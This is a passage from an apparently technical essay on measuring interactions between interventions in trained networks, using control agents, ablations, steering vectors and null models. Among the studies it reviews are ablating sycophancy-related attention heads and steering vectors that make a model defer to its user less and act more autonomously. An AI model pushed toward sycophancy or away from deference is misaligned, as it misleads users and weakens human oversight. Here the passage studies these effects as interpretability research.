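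The formula could be tested on a seventh variant, in which the reasoning-trained model does the reasoning and the tool-trained model writes the queries. According to the formula, this variant's log odds should be *z*(reasoning hybrid) + *z*(tool hybrid) − *z*(base). If the measured log odds were very different, the formula would be incomplete.

A negative λ₂₃ has explanations other than interference during training. The negative values occurred mostly on questions with high accuracy, which Li and colleagues describe as solvable by either skill alone. If either better reasoning or better searching is enough to answer a question, having both can't help much more. The agent with two backup pathways for reaching cheese had a negative interaction for the same reason.

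High accuracy also makes the interaction hard to measure. The log odds of 50 correct answers out of 50 are infinite, so Li and colleagues smooth the counts. Suppose they add half an answer to both the correct and the incorrect counts. If the base model gets 25 of 50 right and the two specialized models get 49 each, their log odds are 0, 3.5 and 3.5. If the effects were additive, the unified model would have log odds of 7.0, or a 99.9% chance of being right. But even if it gets all 50 right, its estimated log odds are only 4.6. The estimated interaction is then λ₂₃ = 4.6 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 0 = −2.4, which is strongly negative even though the unified model made no mistakes.

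On hard questions, the same problem can make λ₂₃ too high. A base model that never succeeds in 50 attempts gets log odds of −4.6, even if its true log odds are far lower. Li and colleagues found that positive values were concentrated on questions with low accuracy, which is the pattern this distortion would produce. They discarded questions that no variant ever answered correctly, but the problem remains when only the base model fails every time. Repeating the analysis on questions where all four relevant variants were right between, say, 10 and 40 times would help check for this distortion.

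They found stronger evidence for interference in a different experiment, where they froze the original model and added two small sets of trainable weights, one for reasoning and one for queries. With this separation, one 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 33.6% when both skills were trained in shared weights. A single added set with the same total capacity did about as well as ordinary shared training, so the gain probably came from the separation. In a 14-billion-parameter model, tested on four sets of questions with three seeds, the gain was smaller, from 48.0% to 49.7%.

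Li and colleagues attribute the interference to the angle between the two skills' gradients, which was close to 90 degrees. An angle near 90 degrees shows that the skills require different changes to the network, but not that those changes conflict. At exactly 90 degrees, a small enough step along one gradient has almost no effect on the other skill's objective. For small steps, the changes conflict only when the angle is more than 90 degrees.

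### What masking can match

Gradient masking is an attractive way to make control agents because it changes one line of the training calculation and leaves the architecture, starting weights and reward alone. However, the training data will still differ between variants, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from text it writes itself. Two variants given the same questions will soon be learning from different answers, and may learn from very different numbers of tokens.

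Masking a skill does not keep it unchanged either. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCPDisCo* that reasoning and tool use share parameters, and that a model's actions depend on the reasoning before them. Training only on reasoning tokens can therefore change the model's queries too.

Masking is also less useful for the mouse. A language model's reasoning and queries are separate stretches of text, but a single move in the maze can take the mouse both toward the cheese and away from the corner, so there are no separate moves for the cheese reward that could be masked. The experimenters could drop the corner reward's contribution to each update, but that would be the same as training on the cheese reward alone, which is how the cheese-only controls are already trained.

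Du and colleagues come closer to changing only the structure of the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use online services, with one reward for relevant and coherent reasoning and another for correct use of the services. The sum of both rewards applied to every token unless masking was used, in which case each reward applied only to its own tokens. The full method also removed the part of each gradient that opposed the other. All versions started from the same model and used the same optimizer.

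| Version | Tasks solved out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 15 |
| Without masking | 23 |
| With masking, but without the gradient correction | 21 |
| Full method | 25 |

These are single training runs, so a difference of two or four tasks could easily be chance. The gradients stayed close to perpendicular throughout and only occasionally conflicted. The experiment gives little reason to think that training on separate rewards produces a very different agent from training on their sum when the architecture is the same, though it is too small to rule this out.

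The same study's results give a rough estimate of the interaction between training and reasoning. Without reasoning, the original model solved 14 tasks and the fully trained model solved 16. With reasoning, the original model solved 15, so additive effects would give 17. The trained model with reasoning solved 25, an interaction of +8 tasks, or about +0.49 in log odds. If we treat the four results as independent, the standard error in log odds is about 0.54, so the sign of the interaction is uncertain.

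### One reward and different architectures

Dulberg and colleagues changed the reward and the architecture together. Other experiments show how much the architecture can matter by itself.

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents to steer toward a target that was visible for only 0.3 seconds, after which an agent had to track its position from its own commands and noisy information about its speed. Each agent consisted of an actor, which chose its movements, and a critic, which estimated future reward and was used only in training. A holistic actor or critic was a single recurrent network. A modular one had a recurrent network that estimated the agent's situation and a second network, without memory, that computed an action or a value from this estimate. Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations of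 actor and critic with the same reward, similar numbers of parameters and eight seeds each.

All four kinds of agent learned to stop close to the target. Zhang and colleagues then changed how strongly the controls responded, or pushed the agents off course. Agents trained with a modular critic corrected for these changes much better than the others, even though the critic was no longer in use. Agents with the same reward and the same actor architecture can therefore respond differently to a disturbance because they were trained with different critics. Control agents need to match the test agents in their critics as well as their actors.

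With ten times as much training, the holistic agents got better at weighing their two sources of information, but they still performed worse than the modular ones. For each test, Zhang and colleagues used the saved version of each agent that had the highest rate of reward on that kind of test. This is a reasonable way to compare the agents at their best, but in an experiment on interaction it would mean choosing networks by how they respond to interventions. That is another reason to decide in advance which saved versions to use.

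One of their tests has the layout needed to calculate an interaction. They added noise to the agents' movements and to the agents' information about their speed, at five levels each, and tested all 25 combinations. They used the results to find out which source of information each agent relied on more, but did not calculate an interaction. Calculating it would give a baseline for two disturbances in agents with one goal and show whether that baseline depends on the architecture. However, their accuracy score has a floor at chance level, so two severe disturbances could seem to interact only because performance can't get much worse.

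Architecture had a similar effect on the performance of Staples's agent, which has a built-in arbiter. The agent trained on the same reward and for the same number of updates as two ordinary networks of similar size. Over six seeds, its average return was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a recurrent network and −4,728 for a network without memory (values closer to zero are better). Its returns also varied more between seeds than those of either ordinary network.

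If a maze version of the arbiter showed more interaction than ordinary blended controls, the difference could reflect its arbitration, its competence or some other feature of how it is built. The design already includes a version with frozen arbiter weights, which would help separate these explanations. The two versions share the same controllers and training history, so any difference in interaction between them would have to come from the arbiter's response.

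## How much interaction has been measured in trained networks

Researchers have measured interaction in trained networks for many reasons unrelated to drives. The most useful measurements for setting a baseline come from networks trained on data with no interaction in it, because any interaction those networks produce must be spurious.

### Networks trained on additive data

In *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026) trained networks to generate the signal of a pulse sensor like those in wearable devices. The sensor shines light into the skin and records how much comes back. In their simulator, the signal depends on how much melanin and blood the skin contains. The networks received a value for each and had to produce the matching signal. Melanin and blood take the place of interventions A and B.

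They split the simulated signals into an additive part (the overall average plus the separate effects of melanin and blood) and a remainder, the interaction. They then multiplied the remainder by a number γ and added it back to the additive part. Setting γ to 1 restores the original signals, and setting it to 0 makes the data perfectly additive while keeping the same separate effects.

The networks never saw one corner of the range during training, either the quarter of combinations with low melanin and little blood or the quarter with high melanin and a lot of blood. Gijsen and colleagues tested them on that corner. The true interaction *I* and the interaction *Î* in a network's output are both lists of numbers, one for each point in the signal, and *Î* can be split into two parts:

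*Î* = α*I* + *I*⊥  and  β = ‖*I*⊥‖ / ‖*I*‖

Here *I*⊥ is the part of *Î* perpendicular to *I*, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The measure α is the share of the true interaction that the network reproduces, and β is the size of the rest of the network's interaction relative to the size of the true interaction. A perfect network has α = 1 and β = 0, and a network that always adds up the separate effects has 0 for both.

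When γ is 0, the data contain no interaction to divide by, so the networks' output is compared with the full-strength interaction that was removed. β was about 0.19 in the low corner and 0.08 in the high corner, so networks trained only on additive data produced an interaction at least 19% and 8% as large, respectively, as the one missing from their data. The true figures could be higher because β excludes any spurious interaction in the same direction as *I*.

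The full-strength interaction is about 5.6% of the size of the total response. If the same ratio holds in the low corner, the spurious interaction there is about 1% of the response. These amounts are small, but the effect that an experiment on arbitration is meant to detect may also be small compared with the interventions' other effects.

The networks generate a signal by starting from random noise and adjusting it in many small steps. One version of the method is designed to add effects together, so at each step it adds the adjustments for the two conditions and subtracts the adjustment for neither. Its output still contained some interaction when γ was 0, because each adjustment depends on the result of the previous ones. An agent that adds its drives at every step could likewise show an interaction in where it ends up after many steps, which is another reason to measure the mouse's logits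 at a single fork.

### Is the baseline a constant?

If every network of a given kind produced the same spurious interaction, a team could measure it once and subtract it from then on. Gijsen and colleagues found that it depended on how well the training data determined the answer. They made the predictions harder in four different systems, this time with the true interactions left in:

| System | How the task became harder | β |
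|---|---|---|
| Pulse signal, high corner | Unseen region grew from 25% to 75% of combinations | 0.12 → 0.25 |
| Yeast exposed to two drugs | Unseen blocks of doses grew from 2×2 to 3×3 | 0.18 → 0.24 |
| Cells with two genes activated | Networks no longer saw both genes in other pairs | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| Molecules with two edits | Networks saw similar molecules, then only the unedited ones, then neither | 0.63 → 0.69 → 0.79 |

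The molecule experiment is the best controlled, because every training set contained 22,076 molecules and the test molecules stayed the same. In the pulse experiment, the training set also shrank from 735,000 examples to 245,000, so the networks had less data as well as a larger gap to fill. The gene comparison is the weakest, because the easier and harder pairs consisted of different genes. Still, β rose in all four systems, and Gijsen and colleagues concluded that spurious interaction does not seem to be a fixed property of a model.

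This could confound the maze experiment, because the forks where the team measures interaction are rare in the test agents' training but common in the control agents'. If unfamiliar situations increase spurious interaction in agents too, the test agents could show more interaction than the controls even without any arbitration. To estimate this effect, the team could train extra control agents without one kind of fork and compare their interaction at those forks with that of the ordinary controls.

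The amount of training also matters. In the pulse experiment, the networks had mostly learned the separate effects after about 10,000 updates, but learning the interaction took at least ten times as long, even for combinations in the training data. Two groups of agents could therefore perform almost equally well while at different stages of learning how their inputs interact. In the gene experiment, the interaction error began to rise after about 30,000 updates, while the overall error kept falling until about 50,000. Saving each network at its lowest overall error would have selected networks whose interaction error was already rising.

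Networks also have interactions before training. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN* (2024) found that interactions in networks with random weights are mainly among medium-sized groups of input variables. Training first weakens the interactions among medium and large groups, then adds new ones among gradually larger groups. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes the first phase as removing irrelevant patterns left by the random starting weights. According to *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), later overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples, adds interactions distributed much like those in the untrained network. Most of these interactions involve many variables, so the pattern may not hold for a pair of interventions.

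How a network is trained can also change the amount of interaction. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) trained small networks on 1,500 examples with 25 inputs and an output that was pure noise. The networks learned interactions among the inputs by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs or activations to zero during training, made these interactions smaller.

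If dropout removes each value with probability *p*, all *k* values that an effect depends on remain with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.5, the network learns an effect of one variable at half the normal rate and an interaction between two variables at a quarter of the normal rate. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced interactions only modestly. When Lengerich and colleagues made it very strong, the networks gave the same output for every input. Control agents therefore need the same dropout and weight decay as the test agents, even if other settings would suit their simpler task better.

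Finally, the measured interaction depends on which quantity researchers choose. A standard way to summarize a pulse signal is to divide its swing during a heartbeat by its average level. When Gijsen and colleagues did this to the networks' output in the high corner, with the full interaction in the data, α fell from about 1.00 to 0.50 and β rose from about 0.07 to 1.90. The networks had reproduced the interaction almost perfectly in the signal itself, but in the summary their spurious interaction was nearly twice the size of the true one. This is an example of the scale effects described earlier, so a baseline measured in logits can't be converted into one for success rates.

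These networks generate signals and don't choose actions, so 0.19 and 0.08 are not estimates for a maze agent. But these values are a good reason to measure the baseline in every experiment, at the same forks and stage of training as in the test agents, rather than reuse a figure from earlier controls.

### A network that plays one game

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots descending aliens while dodging their fire. A separate network compresses each screen into six numbers. The game-playing network receives these numbers for two frames and picks one of six actions.

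The network was the highest-scoring one from 32 runs of an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the best-scoring networks. Since the algorithm selected only for game score, the network had a single training objective. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

Disabling the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than disabling any other single connection. Yet disabling neuron 0 completely, which removes that connection and ten others, did no harm.

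To find out why, Fakhar and Hilgetag measured the interaction between every pair of connections. Their method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A connection's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score when connections are added to a disabled network in random order. For connections *i* and *j*, they calculated

interaction = γ(*i* and *j* as one unit) − γ(*i* with *j* disabled) − γ(*j* with *i* disabled)

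where γ now stands for a Shapley value. For any given set of other disabled connections, this is the same four-way contrast as I. The result is therefore I averaged over many ways of damaging the rest of the network, whereas the maze experiment would measure it in an otherwise intact one.

Of the 1,275 pairs of connections, one had a strong positive interaction, a handful had strong negative ones, and many had tiny interactions in either direction. The pair with the strong positive interaction was the connection from neuron 0 to itself and a connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0.

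Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing." Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. If the self-connection is disabled, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the agent stands idle while the aliens shoot at it. If the input is disabled as well, neuron 0 has little to excite it and the agent plays normally. Disabling the input alone makes no difference.

Let A disable the self-connection and B disable the input from −4. Suppose that A alone lowers the score to 148, the level of random play. The interaction is then 337 − 148 − 337 + 337 = 189 points, more than half of the network's score of 337. As with the cheese agent's two backup pathways, no change of scale could remove this interaction.

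The network was selected only for points, though an observer could easily mistake this mechanism for arbitration, with one process holding back a drive to do nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag note that evolution could have removed the harmful input but instead added a connection to cancel it. Training can leave this kind of clumsy repair in an agent with one goal, and disabling parts of the repair produces a strong interaction.

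The exact number of strong interactions is uncertain. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation, Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 random orders for the pairs, compared with 1,000 for single connections. They then examined pairs more than two standard deviations from the average, a cutoff they call arbitrary. If the interactions were only normally distributed noise, about 58 of the 1,275 pairs would pass it. The evidence for the strongest pair doesn't depend on the cutoff, because they traced how that pair works by recording the neurons' activity.

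The results also come from only one network, so they can't show how much the interaction would vary between networks trained with the same recipe. If it varies as unevenly between networks as it does between pairs in this one, most control agents will have an interaction near zero and a few will have a very large one. The average over eight control agents would then depend heavily on whether they included one of those few.

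### Disabling parts of language models

Larger networks show a similar mixture. A popular test case is GPT-2's completion of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary." *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured interactions among ten attention heads that contribute to this task. Some of the 45 pairs mainly worked together, with each head depending on the other, and some mainly acted as substitutes.

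*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) switched off eleven heads in GPT-2 Small, including backup heads that can take over when the main ones fail. Switching them off one at a time lowered the model's preference for the correct name by amounts that added up to 0.67, while switching them off together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive.

That comparison is a good example of a matched control within a single network, but it matches only the number of heads. If most of the random heads contribute little to this task, their effects will look additive simply because they are small. A stricter control would use heads that each matter about as much to the task as the eleven but belong to unrelated parts of the network.

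Two other studies measured joint effects in this way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) switched off the ten most influential heads for one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and also measured the effect on two other forms. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) worked with several medical language models and switched off attention heads together with important units in other layers. Dividing the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects puts the results side by side, with 1 meaning additive:

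| Parts switched off | Joint effect ÷ sum of separate effects |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, main and backup heads | 1.94 |
| GPT-2 Small, random heads | About 1 |
| Ten sycophancy heads, first form | 0.96 |
| Ten sycophancy heads, other two forms | 1.27 to 1.48 |
| Heads and other units in AlphaMed-8B, a medical model | 0.76 |

The sycophancy result bears most directly on whether a baseline is constant, because switching off the same set of heads had nearly additive effects in one context and clearly more than additive effects in others. Part of that difference may come from the study's use of KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved. KL divergence roughly quadruples when a small shift doubles, so two heads that push the probabilities in the same direction will seem to reinforce each other even if their effects on the logits simply add.

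Among the medical models, only AlphaMed-8B had a large interaction. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* doesn't interpret the smaller interactions because nobody has replicated them. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured interactions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, looked for a rule that predicts their sign, and found none. A team that wants to predict the direction of arbitration's effect, as the control experiment requires, therefore can't assume that the baseline will have the opposite sign or be close to zero.

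### Early experiments with several steering vectors

The maze experiment would add a steering vector, which is a less blunt intervention than switching off parts of a network. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) describes an early attempt to combine several vectors. They made vectors for five behaviors in the language model Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They then measured how often the model chose the answer that matched each behavior on two-option questions.

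Four of the five vectors worked in both directions on their own, and the sycophancy vector did very little. Van der Weij and colleagues then merged all five into one vector in eight ways. The effects were usually smaller than with separate vectors, and some reversed. Only short-sightedness still responded substantially in the intended direction.

Some of this apparent interference could be due to how strongly the vectors were applied. Four of the eight methods averaged the vectors, which adds only a fifth of each, so we would expect weaker effects even without any interaction. Summing the vectors can make the total push too strong. Some of the merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. Each answer was correct for half of the questions, so this moves the score for every behavior toward 50%, whichever vectors are involved.

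van der Weij and colleagues had more success when they added the five vectors at five successive layers. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they did to single vectors, while the effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable. They had expected the vectors to interfere across layers, and concluded that this was less of a problem than merging them. In a separate experiment on coding ability, they also tested scrambled vectors, which contain the same numbers in a different order, but they did not use this control for combinations.

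*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* later found that two vectors can work together if each is added at its own best layer and strength. For example, researchers could make a model answer in another language and more concisely. Some earlier conflicts between behaviors may therefore have come from where and how strongly researchers added the vectors. Combinations also worked better when the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

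### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran a much larger test of pairs in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They made steering vectors for 19 traits, such as humor, optimism and anger, in the language model Qwen3-8B, then added the vectors for every possible pair of traits at the same layer. Both vectors had a strength of 2.5, the highest they tested. A second language model scored each trait in the answers from 0 to 100.

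For each trait, they compared its score under both vectors with its highest score under its own vector alone. They sorted the pairs as follows:

| Label | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points | 64 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 | 67 |
| Destructive | Both traits fall by more than 20 | 40 |

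The rules overlap in some cases and leave gaps in others. If both traits score 90 alone and 65 together, the pair counts as both dominant and destructive. If both score 55 alone and 45 together, the pair fits none of the labels. Since every pair received exactly one label, the sorting must have used another rule, and a different one would change the counts somewhat.

More fundamentally, a pair labeled destructive may have no interaction, because the labels use only two of the four numbers in the formula for I. Suppose anger scores 40 without steering, 80 with its own vector, 10 with a vector for optimism and 50 with both. Adding the optimism vector to the anger vector lowers the score by 30 points, which is enough to count toward a destructive label. But the interaction is 50 − 80 − 10 + 40 = 0, because the optimism vector lowers anger by 30 points with or without the anger vector.

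The limits of the scale can also create an interaction. Suppose sarcasm scores 10 without steering and 70 with either its own vector or a vector for impoliteness. If the effects were additive, using both vectors would give a score of 130, but the highest possible score is 100, so the interaction is at most 100 − 70 − 70 + 10 = −30. Using both vectors at maximum strength makes such cases more likely.

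Comparing with each trait's highest score adds a smaller bias. If a trait did best at another layer or at a lower strength, its score at the shared setting would be lower even on its own. Zeng and colleagues chose the layer that was most often best, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain most of the 40 cases. For a subset of traits steered one at a time, the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and each average came from roughly 200 answers, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. If the paired tests had a similar spread and number of answers, a fall of more than 20 points is far larger than that error. But each pair has only one result, so the tests don't show how many labels would change if the vectors were recomputed from new examples.

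### Would any two strong pushes do the same?

All 40 destructive pairs combine two traits that Zeng and colleagues call "steerable", meaning the model shows them little by default but more when steered. None includes a "natural" trait, which the model already shows strongly. Zeng and colleagues interpret natural traits as anchors that keep a combination from collapsing.

That interpretation rests on only three natural traits out of 19, and all 51 pairs with a natural trait draw on those three. A simpler explanation is that strong pushes in general disrupt the model. By definition, steering raises a natural trait by at most 10 points, so its vector may barely change the model's behavior. A pair with a natural trait would then contain at most one effective push, while a pair of steerable traits would contain two and so be more likely to collapse.

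The vectors' directions partly fit this explanation. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.24 in destructive pairs, 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant pairs. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of *c* add up to a vector of length √(2 + 2*c*), so the combined push is about 1.57 for a typical destructive pair, 1.50 for a constructive one and 1.40 for a dominant one. Destructive pairs push the model furthest, but constructive pairs come second, so length can't be the whole explanation.

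The traits involved also make competition between drives a less obvious explanation. Anger, impoliteness and sarcasm each appear in many destructive pairs. When two of these traits are combined, it is hard to see why drives toward such similar aims would suppress each other. Two similar vectors could more easily push the same activations so far that the model stops writing coherent text, which would lower both scores. Scoring the coherence of the answers for every pair would help check this.

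Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of the same length or vectors made from shuffled labels. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses controls of the first kind for single vectors, along with the vector for another task. The random-vector check suggested for the maze experiment could also be adapted to the 171 pairs:

1. Add the vector for the first trait together with a random vector as long as the second trait's vector, and record how far the first trait falls.
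2. Do the same for the second trait, with a random vector in place of the first.
3. Call the pair destructive if both traits fall by more than 20 points, and repeat with many random vectors.

Each random vector should also have the same cosine similarity to the remaining trait vector as the vector it replaces. Ordinary random vectors are almost perpendicular to the remaining vector, so their sum with it would be shorter than the sum of the two vectors in a real destructive pair.

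If about 40 pairs were still destructive, steering with any two strong vectors would be enough to explain the result. If only five were, at least some of the collapses would depend on the particular traits. The experiment would still need each trait's score without steering and under the other trait's vector alone, because a collapse could otherwise be the sum of the two vectors' separate effects. Repeating it at half strength would show how many of the 40 pairs collapse only when both vectors are at maximum strength.

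## Where matching the control agents is hard

Even with the same architecture, mazes and amount of training, control agents and test agents can differ in ways that change how much two interventions interact. Some of these differences would hide arbitration, and others would look like it.

### Controls that arbitrate too

An agent trained on one reward may still have several drives. In the fifteen maze networks, the cheese's distance from the corner still affected the mouse's choice even when training had placed cheese across the widest region. An agent can also acquire drives toward things that are merely useful for getting cheese, such as open corridors, and some process for choosing between its drives.

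Let N be the interaction from ordinary nonlinearity, and let R_T and R_C be the interactions from arbitration in the test and control agents. If these simply add, the excess is

E = (N + R_T) − (N + R_C) = R_T − R_C

In the earlier worked example, the interaction averaged −0.9 in the test agents and −0.5 in the controls. If N were −0.2 in both groups, arbitration would contribute −0.7 in the test agents and −0.3 in the controls. The excess of −0.4 would be only slightly more than half of the arbitration in the test agents. When arbitration has the same sign in both groups and is weaker in the controls, contamination shrinks the excess without reversing it. A clear excess would still be evidence of arbitration, but one near zero would be much harder to interpret.

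Ecologists had the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they argued about whether competition determines which species live together. Jared Diamond had explained the distribution of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago by competition. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff responded with a null model that shuffled species among islands while keeping fixed the number of islands each species occupied and the number of species on each island. *Research frontiers in null model analysis* (Gotelli, 2001) reviews the dispute and credits *A null model for null models in biogeography* (Colwell and Winkler, 1984) with naming the "Narcissus effect". This occurs when a null model accidentally includes the effect it was meant to leave out, which makes researchers likely to accept a false null hypothesis.

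Suppose two competing bird species live on ten islands and never share one. If each occupies five islands, the chance of no overlap under random shuffling is 1 in 252, so the pattern looks like strong evidence of competition. If one species is so dominant that it occupies nine islands and its rival only one, a null model that keeps these totals gives a 1 in 10 chance of no overlap. The evidence is weaker even though the competition is stronger, because the null model holds fixed the totals that competition produced. Mittelbach (2015) describes a related problem with the pool of species that could colonize a site. Standard models treat this pool as fixed and independent, and largely leave out how ecology and evolution produced it.

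Weiher et al. (1998) report that some null models included so much biology that a significant result became very unlikely. A team training control agents could make the same mistake by matching them too closely to the test agents. The risk is greatest for the blended controls, because their reward favors learning arbitration.

Gotelli recommends testing null models on two kinds of artificial data, one with no pattern and one with a pattern mixed with noise. This also catches the opposite error, the "Jack Horner effect," where a method finds structure in random data. The maze design already allows both tests because the team can measure agents that have a built-in arbiter, both while the arbiter's weights are frozen and while it is working. The team could also add known arbiters to a control group. If half the controls arbitrated as strongly as the test agents, the excess would fall by half,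 and detecting it would take about four times as many networks.

A graded family of agents avoids the problem of contamination, because none of them has to be free of a corner drive. The team could vary how often the cheese is in the corner during training, then measure how strongly the corner influences each network. Suppose the interaction averages −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8 in groups where the corner's influence is 1, 2 and 3 logits. A straight line through these points gives −0.2 at zero influence, which is an estimate of N.

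This estimate assumes that the trend stays linear below the lowest measured influence. Errors in measuring the corner's influence would flatten the line and pull the estimate toward the contaminated averages. Agents in different groups will also have had different amounts of practice at the test forks, which could itself create a trend.

The team can also check the controls' goals by measuring logits, where a weak drive is easier to detect than in counts of which goal the agents reach. Suppose a control agent favors the cheese path by 4 logits and a weak drive toward the corner lowers this to 3.5. The chance of taking the cheese path falls only from 98.2% to 97.1%, a difference of about one mouse in a hundred. The team could compare mazes with equally long routes to the cheese, where the route leads toward the corner in some and away from it in others. The agent would then favor the cheese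 path by 4.5 logits when it leads toward the corner and by 3.5 when it leads away. A habit of turning left could produce the same difference, so the paths toward the corner should start in various directions.

### Controls without a second drive

A control agent that passes these checks may have no second drive for intervention B to act on. If the corner vector has no effect on a cheese-only agent, with or without A, then Y(B) = Y(0) and Y(AB) = Y(A), so the interaction is zero. The *n* = 1 maze network has the same problem with the cheese vector. A baseline of zero would not show that the agent lacks ordinary nonlinearity, so the team needs a different B that changes the agent's choice.

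B could target another part of the same goal. For example, the maze could have two pieces of cheese on one path, with A hiding one and B hiding the other. But either piece alone may be enough to attract the mouse, in which case the two would act like backup pathways. Both interventions would also affect many of the same units. This baseline could therefore be much larger than the baseline for two interventions with less in common.

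B could instead change a belief. For example, A might weaken the agent's response to cheese, while B makes the agent believe there is a wall that could block the way. An agent that maximizes expected reward multiplies the value of the cheese by the chance of reaching it. If this product starts at 4 logits and each intervention halves one factor, either intervention alone lowers it to 2, and both together lower it to 1. The interaction is 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = +1. The earlier model of arbitration also multiplies the cheese drive by a fraction, so an agent reasoning sensibly about one goal can produce the same pattern. Subtracting this baseline could therefore remove real arbitration, but comparing results with it would still show how large an interaction one goal can produce.

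Random directions have no connection to a goal, but matching their effect to a steering vector's is hard. The maze network's steering layer has 32,768 activations, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 1/√32,768, or 1/181. If the network responded linearly, a typical random vector would need to be about 181 times as long as the most efficient vector to change the log odds by the same amount. Random vectors with entries about the size of the cheese vector's already made the mouse's movements incoherent.

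Language models also vary in how they respond to vectors unrelated to the task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, each prompt contained ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled. The study then added a steering vector built from correctly matched examples to restore the right answer. It scored the vector's effect on a scale where 1 is the gain from replacing the final token's activations, at the layer where the vector was added and every later layer, with those from the prompt with correct answers.

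| Vector, all the same length within a model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Three vectors from other prompts or tasks | −0.32 to 0.09 (includes the random vector) | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random vector | Within the range above | 0.18 |

When Qwen changed verbs from present to past tense, another task's vector worked at least as well as the correct vector. A random vector would need to be about three times as long to match the correct one, assuming its effect grew in proportion to its length. In Llama, making an unrelated vector longer might not help at all. For a maze agent, the distant-wall vector suggested earlier may be the nearest practical substitute, if it has the required effect at some moderate strength.

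Another approach is to search the control agent for a second goal that it learned without a separate reward. Researchers looked for goals in an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. They trained linear probes, which are simple models that take a network's activations as input, to predict candidate goals. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that used the raw game state. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. A control team that chose B by a probe's accuracy could easily choose something with no effect.

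The Craftax researchers had more success with weights. They trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, then transferred between 500 and 50,000 weights from a copy to the original. The original then did as well as the copy on the new task. A maze team could use this method to give a cheese-only agent a corner drive. The transferred weights might replace the cheese drive, so the team would have to check that the agent still sought cheese. If it did, it would have two drives but no training on choosing between them, and any interaction would be a baseline for that case.

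Two interventions that both work may still have the same target. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) in a language model that can search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086, but most came from different layers, which makes their angles hard to interpret. All five, including the deference vector, made the model ask the user for help less often. Yap concludes that they mainly move the model along one axis, from deferring to acting independently.

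The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks, because the autonomy score is 1 whenever the model never asks the user, even if it does nothing, and 0 otherwise. At five times its basic strength, the autonomy vector stopped the model from using any tools, which would count as complete autonomy. A better measure is the number of tools the model used, excluding the one for asking the user. At double strength, the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors clearly raised this number by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations, while the other two raised it by only about 0.25.

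Still, those three vectors all made the model more active, despite their different labels and directions. The cheese and corner vectors might also both change something general, such as how readily the mouse leaves its current square. Before measuring an interaction, the team should record how each vector alone affects several behaviors. If the two sets of effects are nearly proportional, the vectors may be the same intervention at different strengths.

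### Different starting points

Agents with different goals visit different parts of a maze, so if the team measured interactions wherever the agents went, the results would come from different sets of forks. The team can instead place every agent at the same forks, but a fork may still be familiar to one group and unfamiliar to another. Using forks that all groups reached fairly often in training can reduce this problem.

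Agents at the same fork can also start from different log odds. The starting point inside the network can affect the interaction even when the team measures it in logits. In the earlier agent with one rectified linear unit, A lowers the unit's input by 1.5 and B lowers it by 1.0. If the input starts at 2.0, the interaction is 0.5. If it starts at 4.0, with the same mechanism and interventions, the four outputs are 4.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the interaction is zero.

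Differences of this kind can create an excess between groups that work in exactly the same way. In the following invented results, the interaction depends only on how strongly an agent favors the cheese path at the start:

| | Interaction at forks with a weak preference | Interaction at forks with a strong preference | Share of forks with a weak preference | Average interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
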